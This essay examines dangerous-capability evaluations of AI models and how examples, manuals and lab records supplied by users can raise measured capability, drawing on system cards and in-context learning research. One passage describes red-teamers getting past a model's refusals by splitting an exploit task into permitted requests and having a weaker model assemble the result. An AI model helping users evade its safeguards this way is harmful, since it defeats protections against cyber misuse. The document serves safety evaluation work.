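# Dangerous-capability evaluations and the performance gained from examples and documents that users supply

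## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the material that users add

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with suitable software around them, work through long tasks on a computer. Developers run many of the tests themselves and bring in outside evaluators for others. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe outside tests as part of the risk assessment that leading companies now make before release.

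Developers use the results when deciding on release and safeguards. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires senior leadership to approve the protections for any model that exceeds a critical threshold before it is deployed. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of its Claude Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In August OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that rating after more tests. The company had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It released the model on 3 September and planned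 to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

A test can also determine which version of a model a user gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everybody, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and pass verification.

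If a test misses a capability that the model has, the developer may release the model with too little protection. Charnock and colleagues call such a miss a false negative. One of several possible causes is that users give the model material that the evaluator may not have had. For example, a biologist might paste in the record of a failed experiment, an engineer might open a whole code repository, and a technician might add a procedure that the workshop has followed for years.

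### The four steps of an evaluation

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides an evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of the risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from the result to the real risk. Anthropic's biology tests of September 2026 are an example of this process.

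Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report that accompanies the model's release, defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to new kinds of weapon.

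Nobody can responsibly test either ability by having someone build a weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. Anthropic's included two long planning tasks in virology and the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn that performance on a safe proxy does not always predict performance on the task of concern, and they want researchers to check the prediction on similar tasks before relying on it.

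Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of the effort goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and a working loop. A better harness can improve performance greatly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. In several biology tests, refusals would have lowered the scores, so Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the training that makes it decline harmful requests.

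Extrapolating from test scores requires judgement. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold and applied the corresponding protections. It trusted another proxy much less, a test in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening of gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic doubts that a good score on this test means the designs would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test.

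Each step thus depends on an assumption. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions that they have thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxy is valid, and that the elicitation was adequate.

User-supplied material bears most directly on the last of these. In Redwood Research's account, a "red team" of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and the elicitation is good enough if the team is more capable than those people. Redwood Research compares the two groups on labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the likely pool of lone terrorists, and they can read the same published research. This argument is sensible, but it does not account for a user's own files, which even a more capable red team may lack.

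### In-context learning

Files matter because a model can improve at a task without further training. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and those weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The output also depends on the context, which is everything the model is given to read before and while it answers, including instructions, examples and files. Changing the context can therefore correct a wrong answer even though the weights are the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) describes the basic form, in which the user adds a few examples to the prompt. The improvement is lost when the examples are removed.

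A demonstration is an example of a similar task, placed in the context with its solution. Zero-shot prompting includes no demonstrations, few-shot prompting includes a handful, and many-shot prompting includes dozens to thousands. An open-book test provides the document that contains the needed information, and a closed-book test withholds it. AI agents are models that act through a harness over many steps. Their users can also supply skills, which are reusable folders of written procedures, scripts and reference files that an agent can load for a kind of task.

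*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates two ways that examples in a prompt can help a model. In task recognition, the examples show the model which familiar task it faces. A few film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to show that the task is judging sentiment, and a model can then do it reasonably well even if the examples do not show which label belongs to which review. In task learning, the model picks up a new rule from the pairs themselves. To isolate task learning, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols and reshuffled their meanings for every prompt, so that the model could not get the answer from earlier training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns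 from bulk text. A higher score after someone adds examples is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the model learned anything from them.

### One task in four contexts

Finding the error in a routine laboratory protocol is a harmless task that is common in tests of AI models. For *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) had experts plant one error in a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would clearly ruin the result. The experts then described the failed experiment and asked for the cause. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) lists three other test sets built around a planted error. Under the classification in *LabCompiler* (2026), the error may be a wrong value or reagent, a missing step, or two distant steps that no longer agree. OpenAI has used the same kind of question to test biological capability. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes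 a set of 52 protocols, with three questions on each, that scientists wrote from their own bench work and that are not available online.

Suppose a student tries to copy a stretch of DNA 3,000 letters long with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method in which an enzyme copies DNA over repeated cycles of heating and cooling. The protocol allows 30 seconds per cycle for copying, but the enzyme, a new product, needs a minute for every 1,000 letters. The student gets no full-length copy and asks a model why.

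A model given only the question will probably suggest several possible causes, such as the temperature, the short DNA pieces that start the copying, the time, or a stale reagent. All are reasonable, but a grader who wants one cause may mark the answer wrong. Laurent and colleagues knew that models do this, so they added a line to their questions asking for a single important error.

Now the student puts three solved cases before the question. Each describes a failed experiment, the one step that went wrong, and why. The model follows this pattern and gives a single cause. Its choice may also be better if the cases involve similar faults, but it still has no information about how fast this enzyme works.

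The manufacturer's manual contains that number. With the manual in context, the model can work out that the step needs three minutes and that the protocol allows only half a minute. It can also miss the line, since the manual contains much other material. Laurent and colleagues observed something similar with scientific figures. Models did best when given only the image, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves.

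The first troubleshooting step in an expert's checklist might be to multiply the length of the DNA by the enzyme's copying time. If the student had used an old, common enzyme, that advice could have been enough, because the model would have seen the copying time many times in training, could do the multiplication, and had only failed to combine the two. With the new enzyme, the checklist points the model to the right step, but the model still lacks the copying time.

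### What the material does, and why it matters for risk

Material that users supply can show the model what form of answer is wanted, bring out knowledge it already has, or give it knowledge it lacks. One document may do all three, and its effect depends on the model as well as the document. A manual that has been online for ten years may only help a model recall what it learned in training, while one printed last week adds facts that no training run has included.

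*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models almost entirely on knowledge they lack. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing new, altered or obscure material, such as the complete legal system of an invented country, and set tasks that depend on that material. Even with the contexts, GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved only 23.7% of the tasks. In a check without the contexts, the solving rate fell below 1%.

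These functions have different implications for risk assessment. If examples raise a score only by improving the format of the answers, the low score was mostly a measurement error. A person who wants help can understand a badly formatted reply, and the evaluator can fix the problem with a clearer instruction. The exception is output that goes straight into other software, where a command in the wrong format fails for the user as well. If the material brings out knowledge already in the weights, the concern is greater, because anyone who finds the right prompt can get the same result without a special document. In that case, the original test gave a false negative that more elicitation might have prevented.

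Prompting cannot make a model produce a figure that it has never encountered and cannot work out, so the evaluator has to obtain the document that contains the figure or write a realistic substitute. Only people who have the document gain the added capability, and there may be very few of them. Some of the gain also comes from the document itself, since the student who reads the manual may well spot the error without a model.

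### Context gain, uplift and missed uplift

The simplest measure looks at the model alone. Context gain is a model's success rate with user-supplied material minus its success rate on the same tasks without it. With *p*ₘ for the first rate and *p*₀ for the second:

*G* = *p*ₘ − *p*₀

A model that already passes most of the tasks has little room to improve. Normalised gain allows for this by dividing the context gain by the share of tasks that the model failed without the material:

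*g* = (*p*ₘ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Either figure can be negative, and the normalised gain has no value if the model failed nothing to begin with.

Risk from misuse depends on what people can do, so the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it, given the same other resources. Researchers estimate it by comparing groups of similar people. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They insist that people working alone keep their search engines and reference works, since an artificially weak comparison would inflate the result. Impressions from people who had the model are no substitute for this comparison. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos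 5.2. They may be right, but they were estimating uplift without having had to attempt the task without the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. The ratio becomes infinite when a person could achieve nothing alone, and they treat that case as a warning in its own right. A difference is more convenient when the question concerns added material. Let *A* stand for what people achieve with the AI model and *H* for what they achieve without it, and let the subscripts show whether they have their own material (m) or not (0). Then:

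*U*₀ = *A*₀ − *H*₀

*U*ₘ = *A*ₘ − *H*ₘ

Missed uplift is the uplift when users have their own material minus the uplift measured when they do not:

*M* = *U*ₘ − *U*₀ = (*A*ₘ − *A*₀) − (*H*ₘ − *H*₀)

The last expression is the useful one. It subtracts how much the material helps people without the model from how much it helps people with the model. A document that helps both groups equally produces no missed uplift, however much it raises the model's score. Missed uplift can be negative if the material lets people finish the job without the model. It is large when people can do little with the material until a model helps them apply it. A large context gain is therefore a reason to look for missed uplift, but it can't replace measuring it.

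If a developer has tested a model only without user material, most of this remains unknown. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a completed task sets a lower bound on the model's capability (whether testing can ever supply an upper bound is in dispute). They also note that a model with only some of the component skills for a dangerous task might acquire the rest through in-context learning, and that evaluators find it hard to predict when this will happen. The developer still does not know how far the tested performance lies below what the deployed model can do once users add their own examples, documents and procedures, or how much of that gap is uplift those users could not have had without the model.

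## What current evaluations give the model, and what they leave out

Evaluators often give a model much more than a bare question. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, the model often had a computer and hours to use it. In three of the four cybersecurity tests, it also had a file that pointed to the flaw it was meant to exploit. Most of the material that evaluations leave out belongs to a particular user, such as unpublished measurements, notes on failed attempts and in-house procedures.

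The table lists the conditions Anthropic reports for its biology and cybersecurity tests. "Not stated" means Anthropic's description of the test does not mention the condition. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

| Test | Material supplied | Tools and web access | Time and attempts | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming of weapons scenarios | Not stated | Usually web search and research tools | Not stated | Experts and non-experts |
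| Planning a defence against an engineered crop disease | Not stated | Usually web search and research tools | 16 hours | Biologists paired with specialists in language models |
| RNA design | RNA sequences with measured scores | Graphics processor and scientific software; web access not stated | Two hours of tool use, one million tokens; eight attempts | None |
| RNA design with earlier reports | The same data, plus eight scored reports by an older model | As above | 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens; eight attempts | None |
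| Virus shell prediction | The normal shell sequence; in some versions a protein model or public sequences | Graphics processor and machine-learning software; no internet | 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens; eight attempts per version | None |
| ExploitBench | A flawed build of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it | The benchmark's own harness; web access not stated | 300 turns; five attempts per flaw in each of two modes | None |
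| OSS-Fuzz | A fully patched program and an entry point for testing it | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes found by an older model, in 50 categories | A container with Firefox's JavaScript engine; web access not stated | Five attempts per category | None |
| ExploitGym | Source code, build settings and an input that triggers the flaw | A container with the running target; web access not stated | Two or six hours | None |

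For the virology planning tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test and the DNA-screening test, Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for the set-up.

The eight scored reports are the closest items in the table to demonstrations, because each shows an earlier attempt at the same task and its score. Anthropic does not mention giving the model a user's own procedures or laboratory records in any of the tests.

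Repeated attempts also help the model less than they appear to, because Anthropic uses them mainly to average out luck, whereas an attacker who can check whether an exploit works needs only one success. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs. In half of those runs, the harness told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This instruction, which any user could type, raised the average from 11.80 to 12.61 of the 16 steps that the benchmark counts.

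SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, gave OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026 a similar mixture of tests. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers difficult questions about laboratory work and longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In one of these tasks, ReproBAIT, the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from scientific papers. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from its model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

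*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another test, Bio-Probe. The model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. The background resembles what a scientist would paste into a conversation, so this test includes something close to user-supplied material.

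### What a working laboratory would add

Anthropic ran the RNA and virus shell tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs viruses for gene therapy. Both tests use unpublished data, and each leaves out something that a laboratory doing the work would normally have.

In the RNA test, the model gets sequences with scores from an experiment, but no description of what the experiment measured. It has to find patterns in the scores, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new sequences that should score highly. In the virus shell test, the model has the biological context but no measurements for the viruses in the test. It must predict whether altered versions of an adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that carries DNA in gene therapy, will still assemble properly. A laboratory that had worked on such a virus for a year would know what it had measured and have the results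 on file.

This gap matters more for Anthropic's higher risk level, CB-2, than for CB-1. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which may well have earlier results of their own. The undergraduate-level users considered under CB-1 are more likely to depend on public information, though they could still work in a laboratory with good records.

Anthropic varied the material in the virus shell test, and the best model differed between versions. Mythos 5.1 scored highest both with no extra material and when it could train on a large public collection of protein sequences. When the training data included a related but different type of the virus, the older Claude Opus 5 did slightly better. Anthropic found that both models handled the potentially misleading data sensibly, and it does not regard the difference as a loss of dangerous capability. Even so, a developer can't assume that the strongest model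 without added material will also be the strongest with it.

### The RNA test with earlier reports

The second RNA test comes close to measuring a context gain. Every model read the same eight reports, in which Claude Mythos Preview had described its attempts at the task, together with the scores. Anthropic told each model to improve on those approaches.

Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports than without them. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 improved on every measure except prediction accuracy over all sequences, where the effect was marginal or negative. Anthropic treats the result as an early sign of how well a model learns from previous attempts, an ability that any long design project depends on.

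However, the size of the gain is hard to interpret because the models with reports also had 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and twice as many tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. A third group with 24 hours and no reports could have separated the two effects, but Anthropic gives no results for such a group.

In September 2026, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they suspected that the shorter RNA test had not drawn out the model's best performance. The human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at list price. The reviewers put a comparable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget, publish scores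 at several budgets, or justify the one it had chosen.

Money is a crude basis for this comparison because a model can write and run code much faster than a scientist. The better scores in the 24-hour test are equally consistent with the reviewers' suspicion and with the reports having helped. Results from the missing third group would provide evidence on both questions.

The reviewers were more worried about how much the CB-2 decision depended on a few people's judgement. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts in all, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it zero, the score for help no better than textbooks and simple web searches. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not asked an outside organisation to check its chemical and biological findings.

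Disagreement of that size might reflect the experts' standards, their scenarios, or what each of them put into the conversation. The Anthropic staff scientists who joined the red teaming said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information. A participant's knowledge is therefore part of the elicitation even when they supply no files. Software can also interfere. In the later exercises with Mythos 5.2, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, teams reported significant problems that came from particular products and tools and not necessarily from the model.

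### What the rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, sets two standards for elicitation. Evaluators should match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, and they should match the setting in which the developer expects people to use it. The code's examples of matching the setting are equivalent scaffolding (another word for the harness) and tool access. A user's documents fit well within both standards, but the code does not mention them, and a developer could plausibly argue that it had complied without including them in its evaluations.

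OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves a similar gap. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI says its tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. It then lists the strongest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise describes the model as having critical cyber capability "with the right tools and access". Access to a target might include its internal documentation or mean only a network connection.

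Anthropic describes its automated tests as "carefully curated to maximally elicit specific model capabilities". It also warns that they may miss what happens in real research environments, and that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most scientific help from a model. These statements are compatible, because a team can get the best possible score on a task as written and still learn little about how the model would perform on it with a year of laboratory notes attached.

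All these standards depend on a judgement about who the adversary is. Unless the evaluator specifies what files that adversary would have, nobody can check whether the test matched them.

### Why evaluators leave user material out

One reason is that developers want to compare a new model with older ones and with people, and even small changes to a test can affect the comparison. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer thinking settings, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but if a change of settings can reorder two similar models, a different set of documents could too.

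Anthropic gave every model the same eight RNA reports for this reason. It still could not compare the models directly with people, because the human participants had never seen earlier attempts. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the benchmark's standard harness instead of its own, and it warns that its results may not be comparable with public leaderboards. It reports 222 complete exploits in 410 runs. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives GPT-6 Astra's score on the same benchmark as 100%. Without the same harness, budget and measure, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the models.

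Evaluators also worry about leaked answers. A model may have read the solution to a public test in training, or may find it online if it has web access. ExploitBench uses flaws from after 2023, and Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so the model could have read about some of them. Unpublished material avoids this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists TroubleshootingBench, the set of questions about unpublished laboratory protocols that OpenAI used in 2025. But evaluators have to keep such material private, which makes the test hard for outsiders to check.

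Collecting realistic records also takes time and labor. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. In between, OpenAI changed the configurations under test, partly because SecureBio had found that one of them rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. An evaluator could hardly collect such records from several laboratories in that time, so it would need to prepare them beforehand. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious studies, including uplift trials, for models that do not advance the state of the art.

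Some material is too sensitive to use in an evaluation. A company may refuse to share its procedures, and an evaluator who wrote a convincing set of notes for a weapons project would have created a dangerous document. Evaluators can use harmless substitutes. Turner cites a test in which Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. The same approach would work for records and procedures, although the evaluator would have to show that the harmless files helped the model about as much as the sensitive ones would.

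Evaluators also have a technical reason to leave out demonstrations in particular. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek advised users of R1, its reasoning model released in January 2025, to describe the problem directly and leave out examples, because examples lowered the model's performance. That advice may justify testing a model without demonstrations, but not without manuals or experimental records, which supply facts.

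### What an agent can find for itself

A red team with web search has less need for a user to supply public documents, such as a published paper or the manual of a common instrument, because the model can look for them. ReproBAIT suggests that a current model can do a great deal with such papers. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, and SecureBio found that it sometimes did better than the published baselines.

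Finding the right paper is a separate difficulty. In tests by Laurent and colleagues, models did worse when they had to search for a paper than when someone provided it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 almost never invented references but sometimes misstated what a real paper had concluded, and only people who knew the field were likely to notice. A user who supplies the right passage and knows what it means may therefore get more from the model than one who lets it search.

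An agent cannot find most private material by searching, such as an unpublished failed experiment, a company's closed code repository, or a technician's pencilled changes to a procedure. Such material is unlikely to be in the model's weights either. Anthropic says that its web crawler does not visit pages that require a password or sign-in, although the company also trains on private datasets and other sources. An agent might be able to log in with its user's account if the user allows it, but then the user is supplying the material.

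A model may not use the information that users supply. Anthropic's red teams told Mythos 5.1 about practical limits, such as little laboratory space and few staff, but the model sometimes produced plans that ignored them. Anthropic also found that the model tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, so weak questions led to weak answers. Users' private notes could make this worse if they contain a mistaken diagnosis of the problem.

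Users can also take material from one model and give it to another. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on tasks that involved reproducing exploits for publicly documented flaws. Fable blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the work into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explanations of a type of flaw, small utilities, and fixes with tests. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. In three others, a less capable model assembled an exploit from what Fable had written. In the remaining session, on the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, Fable wrote some of the components and, when asked, ran the script that combined them. The other model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

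A test of either model alone would not have included this exchange. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have reached comparable results without Fable's help. If so, the borrowed material added little to what an attacker could already do. Evaluators could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks with and without the material.

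## When worked examples raise or lower performance

Researchers have compared models' performance with and without demonstrations in this way since at least 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran the model on more than two dozen sets of language tasks with an instruction alone, with one demonstration, and with as many demonstrations as would fit. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, so usually 10 to 100 fit. The table gives its accuracy on five of the tests. The last two columns compare several demonstrations with none.

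| Test | No examples | One | Several | Context gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 6.9 points | 0.19 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 27.1 points | 0.32 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 15.3 points | 0.18 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 10.2 points | 0.43 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.4% | 53.2% | 51.5% | 0.1 points | 0.00 |

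The first three tests are closed-book quizzes. The demonstrations were other questions with their answers, so they were unlikely to contain the facts GPT-3 needed, and most of the extra correct answers must have come from its weights. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, differed from GPT-3's training data, and that the examples helped it adjust. Anyone who saw only the 14.4% score would have badly underestimated how much factual information the model had stored.

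The LAMBADA test requires a model to predict the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt showed that the answer had to be a single word, so GPT-3 gave some weight to longer continuations that also made sense. Several fill-in-the-blank examples fixed this, although accuracy was lower with one example than with none. Much of the gain therefore came from showing the answer format, which would mean little in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The same format lowered the accuracy of the smallest GPT-3 model by almost 20%. On many of the tests, larger models benefited more from examples, so the effect of examples on a small model is a poor guide to their effect on a large one.

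### From dozens of examples to thousands

By 2024, GPT-4o could read 128,000 tokens at once and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to a million. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) used this capacity to show the models up to about 2,000 labelled images before asking about a new one. With the best number of examples, each model's score rose by an average of 17 points across ten image-classification datasets. Gemini's accuracy rose from 36% to 74% at recognising land use in satellite pictures, and from 26% to 55% at recognising eye diseases.

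To compare the models, Jiang and colleagues fitted a simple curve to each dataset:

*p*(*N*) ≈ *p*₀ + *b* · log₁₀(*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of examples, *p*₀ is the score without any, and *b* is roughly the number of points added by each tenfold increase in examples, whether from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Gemini's *b* was 20.6 for the satellite pictures and 3.0 for finding tumours in tissue samples.

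GPT-4o's results fitted the curve less well. On many datasets its accuracy fell sharply with the first examples and recovered only after many more, so an evaluator who stopped early would have recorded a loss. On pictures of pets, the fitted slope was negative even though accuracy rose 11 points at the best number of examples. The 17-point average somewhat overstates the gain, because it uses the number of examples that worked best for each dataset. An evaluator would have to choose that number using questions separate from the test questions.

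In one dataset, the task was to judge from a picture of a molecule whether the drug would bind to its target. Both models started at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and neither exceeded 55.5%. More examples may not help if a model cannot detect what distinguishes the positive cases from the negative ones. Two open-weight models also failed to benefit from examples, although Gemini improved on the same tasks.

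### How the curve depends on the task

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 models on 21 tasks, with between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens of examples. Classification improved steadily as examples were added. Summarization also improved, but with diminishing gains. Translation barely changed, and results on science questions and symbolic puzzles were erratic. Mathematics improved only when the examples included the working and the model was strong.

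The reason seems to be that classification lets a model rely on similar examples. Zou and colleagues removed the 10% of examples most similar to each question and, in separate runs, the 10% least similar. In classification, removing the most similar examples lowered performance much more. When two models sorted customers' requests, the most similar 10% of examples alone worked nearly as well as the full set. On most reasoning tasks, which examples were removed made little difference.

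Very long prompts could sharply lower scores. On the tasks where similar cases helped little, Mistral Large scored 61 with both 1,000 and 16,000 tokens of examples, then 50 with 64,000 and 17 with 128,000. Llama 3.1 70B held up until 64,000 tokens and then fell from 54 to 19, while Qwen2 72B stayed at about 48 throughout. At the longest setting, Llama repeated itself in loops and got sums wrong that it had done correctly with a shorter prompt. Zou and colleagues suspect that it had too little training on long texts. If so, the fall reflects a weakness in handling length, which newer models may not share, and is weak evidence about the value of the examples.

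Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, found a similar rise and fall in mathematics. Four small models improved with the first examples, peaked and then declined. The performance of two models built for long contexts dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. Before the peak, three examples improved a model as much as further training on 5,000 solved problems.

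The quality of the examples may matter more than their number. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro many random subsets of the available examples and used the scores to estimate how much each example contributed. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best examples worked almost as well as all 42. On a task about recognising geometric shapes, the best 10 did at least as well as the worst 30. In two of the three tasks they examined closely, accuracy peaked early and then fell as they added weaker examples. A user with five well-chosen cases could therefore get more from a model than an evaluator with a hundred random ones.

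Most dangerous-capability tasks resemble the reasoning tasks more than classification. A model that has to find the fault in a protocol, or turn a software flaw into a working exploit, usually can't copy the answer from the most similar earlier case. The large gains in classification are therefore a poor guide to how much examples will help with such tasks. They may be a better guide for Anthropic's virus shell test, where a laboratory's past measurements could serve as examples.

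### Solved problems and reasoning models

DeepSeek's advice to leave examples out of prompts for R1 may have reflected the quality of the examples available. The worked examples in common benchmarks dated from the time of weaker models, and their short solutions might hold back a model that could reason better on its own. In *From Harm to Help* (September 2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues tested this by supplying much better examples. For each question, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the closest matches and put these in the prompt, including R1's long reasoning. They tested five small and mid-sized open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

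Accuracy fell in all five models. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, one example cut accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one example cut accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three cut it by 4 to 8%. Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's output, so the style of the examples being unfamiliar cannot explain their losses.

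Wang and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that a model copies surface features. In one case the solved problem and the new one both used the digits 1 to 8. The solved problem asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The new problem was about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the two groups and the total of 18 without working through the conditions for divisibility. (As it happens, divisibility by 11 does require two sums of 18 here, so this illustration is weaker than they suggest. The measured losses do not depend on it.)

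The second cause is that a model fails to apply a worked example's strategy to a new problem. Another worked example turned an abstract rule into a list of the neighbouring pairs it ruled out. The new problem had 16 chairs in a row, and no occupied chair could have both its neighbours occupied. Listing the neighbouring chairs would have shown that this rule allows two occupied chairs in a row but not three. The model skipped the list and assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could be occupied, so it solved a different problem.

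### Extracting the lesson before solving

One way to limit copying is to remove the example before the model answers. Wang and colleagues let a model reason with the example in view, then had it answer using only the question and that reasoning. This recovered some of the loss, but the models still did worse than with no example because their reasoning had already picked up the wrong material.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the solved example out of the reasoning as well:

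1. The model compares the two questions and writes down how they resemble each other and how they differ.
2. It reads this comparison together with the worked solution, and notes which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from the question and those notes, with the worked solution out of view.

With this method, GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 48% on AIME 2025, up from 34% when it answered directly. Three open reasoning models gained 4 to 6 points. An extended version, in which the model also criticises and revises its reasoning, raised their gains to 7 to 10 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points.

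Some of this improvement comes from the extra work the method makes the model do on each question, not from the examples. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues had the three open models answer each question three times without examples and took each model's most common answer. On AIME, Insight-to-Solve beat this by only 1 to 3 points. The extended version scored slightly lower than a vote among 32 answers on AIME, but higher than the vote for two of the three models on GPQA. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so GPT-4.1's 14 points amount to about four of them.

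The advantage of the extracted lesson is therefore small. Even so, one 7-billion-parameter model scored below its unaided accuracy when a solved problem was pasted into its prompt, but above it when the model first extracted the lesson. An evaluator who pastes in some examples and sees no gain can't conclude that examples don't help, because that tests only one way of using them. A user could easily find another by accident, for instance by asking a model to explain the trick in an old solution before mentioning the new problem.

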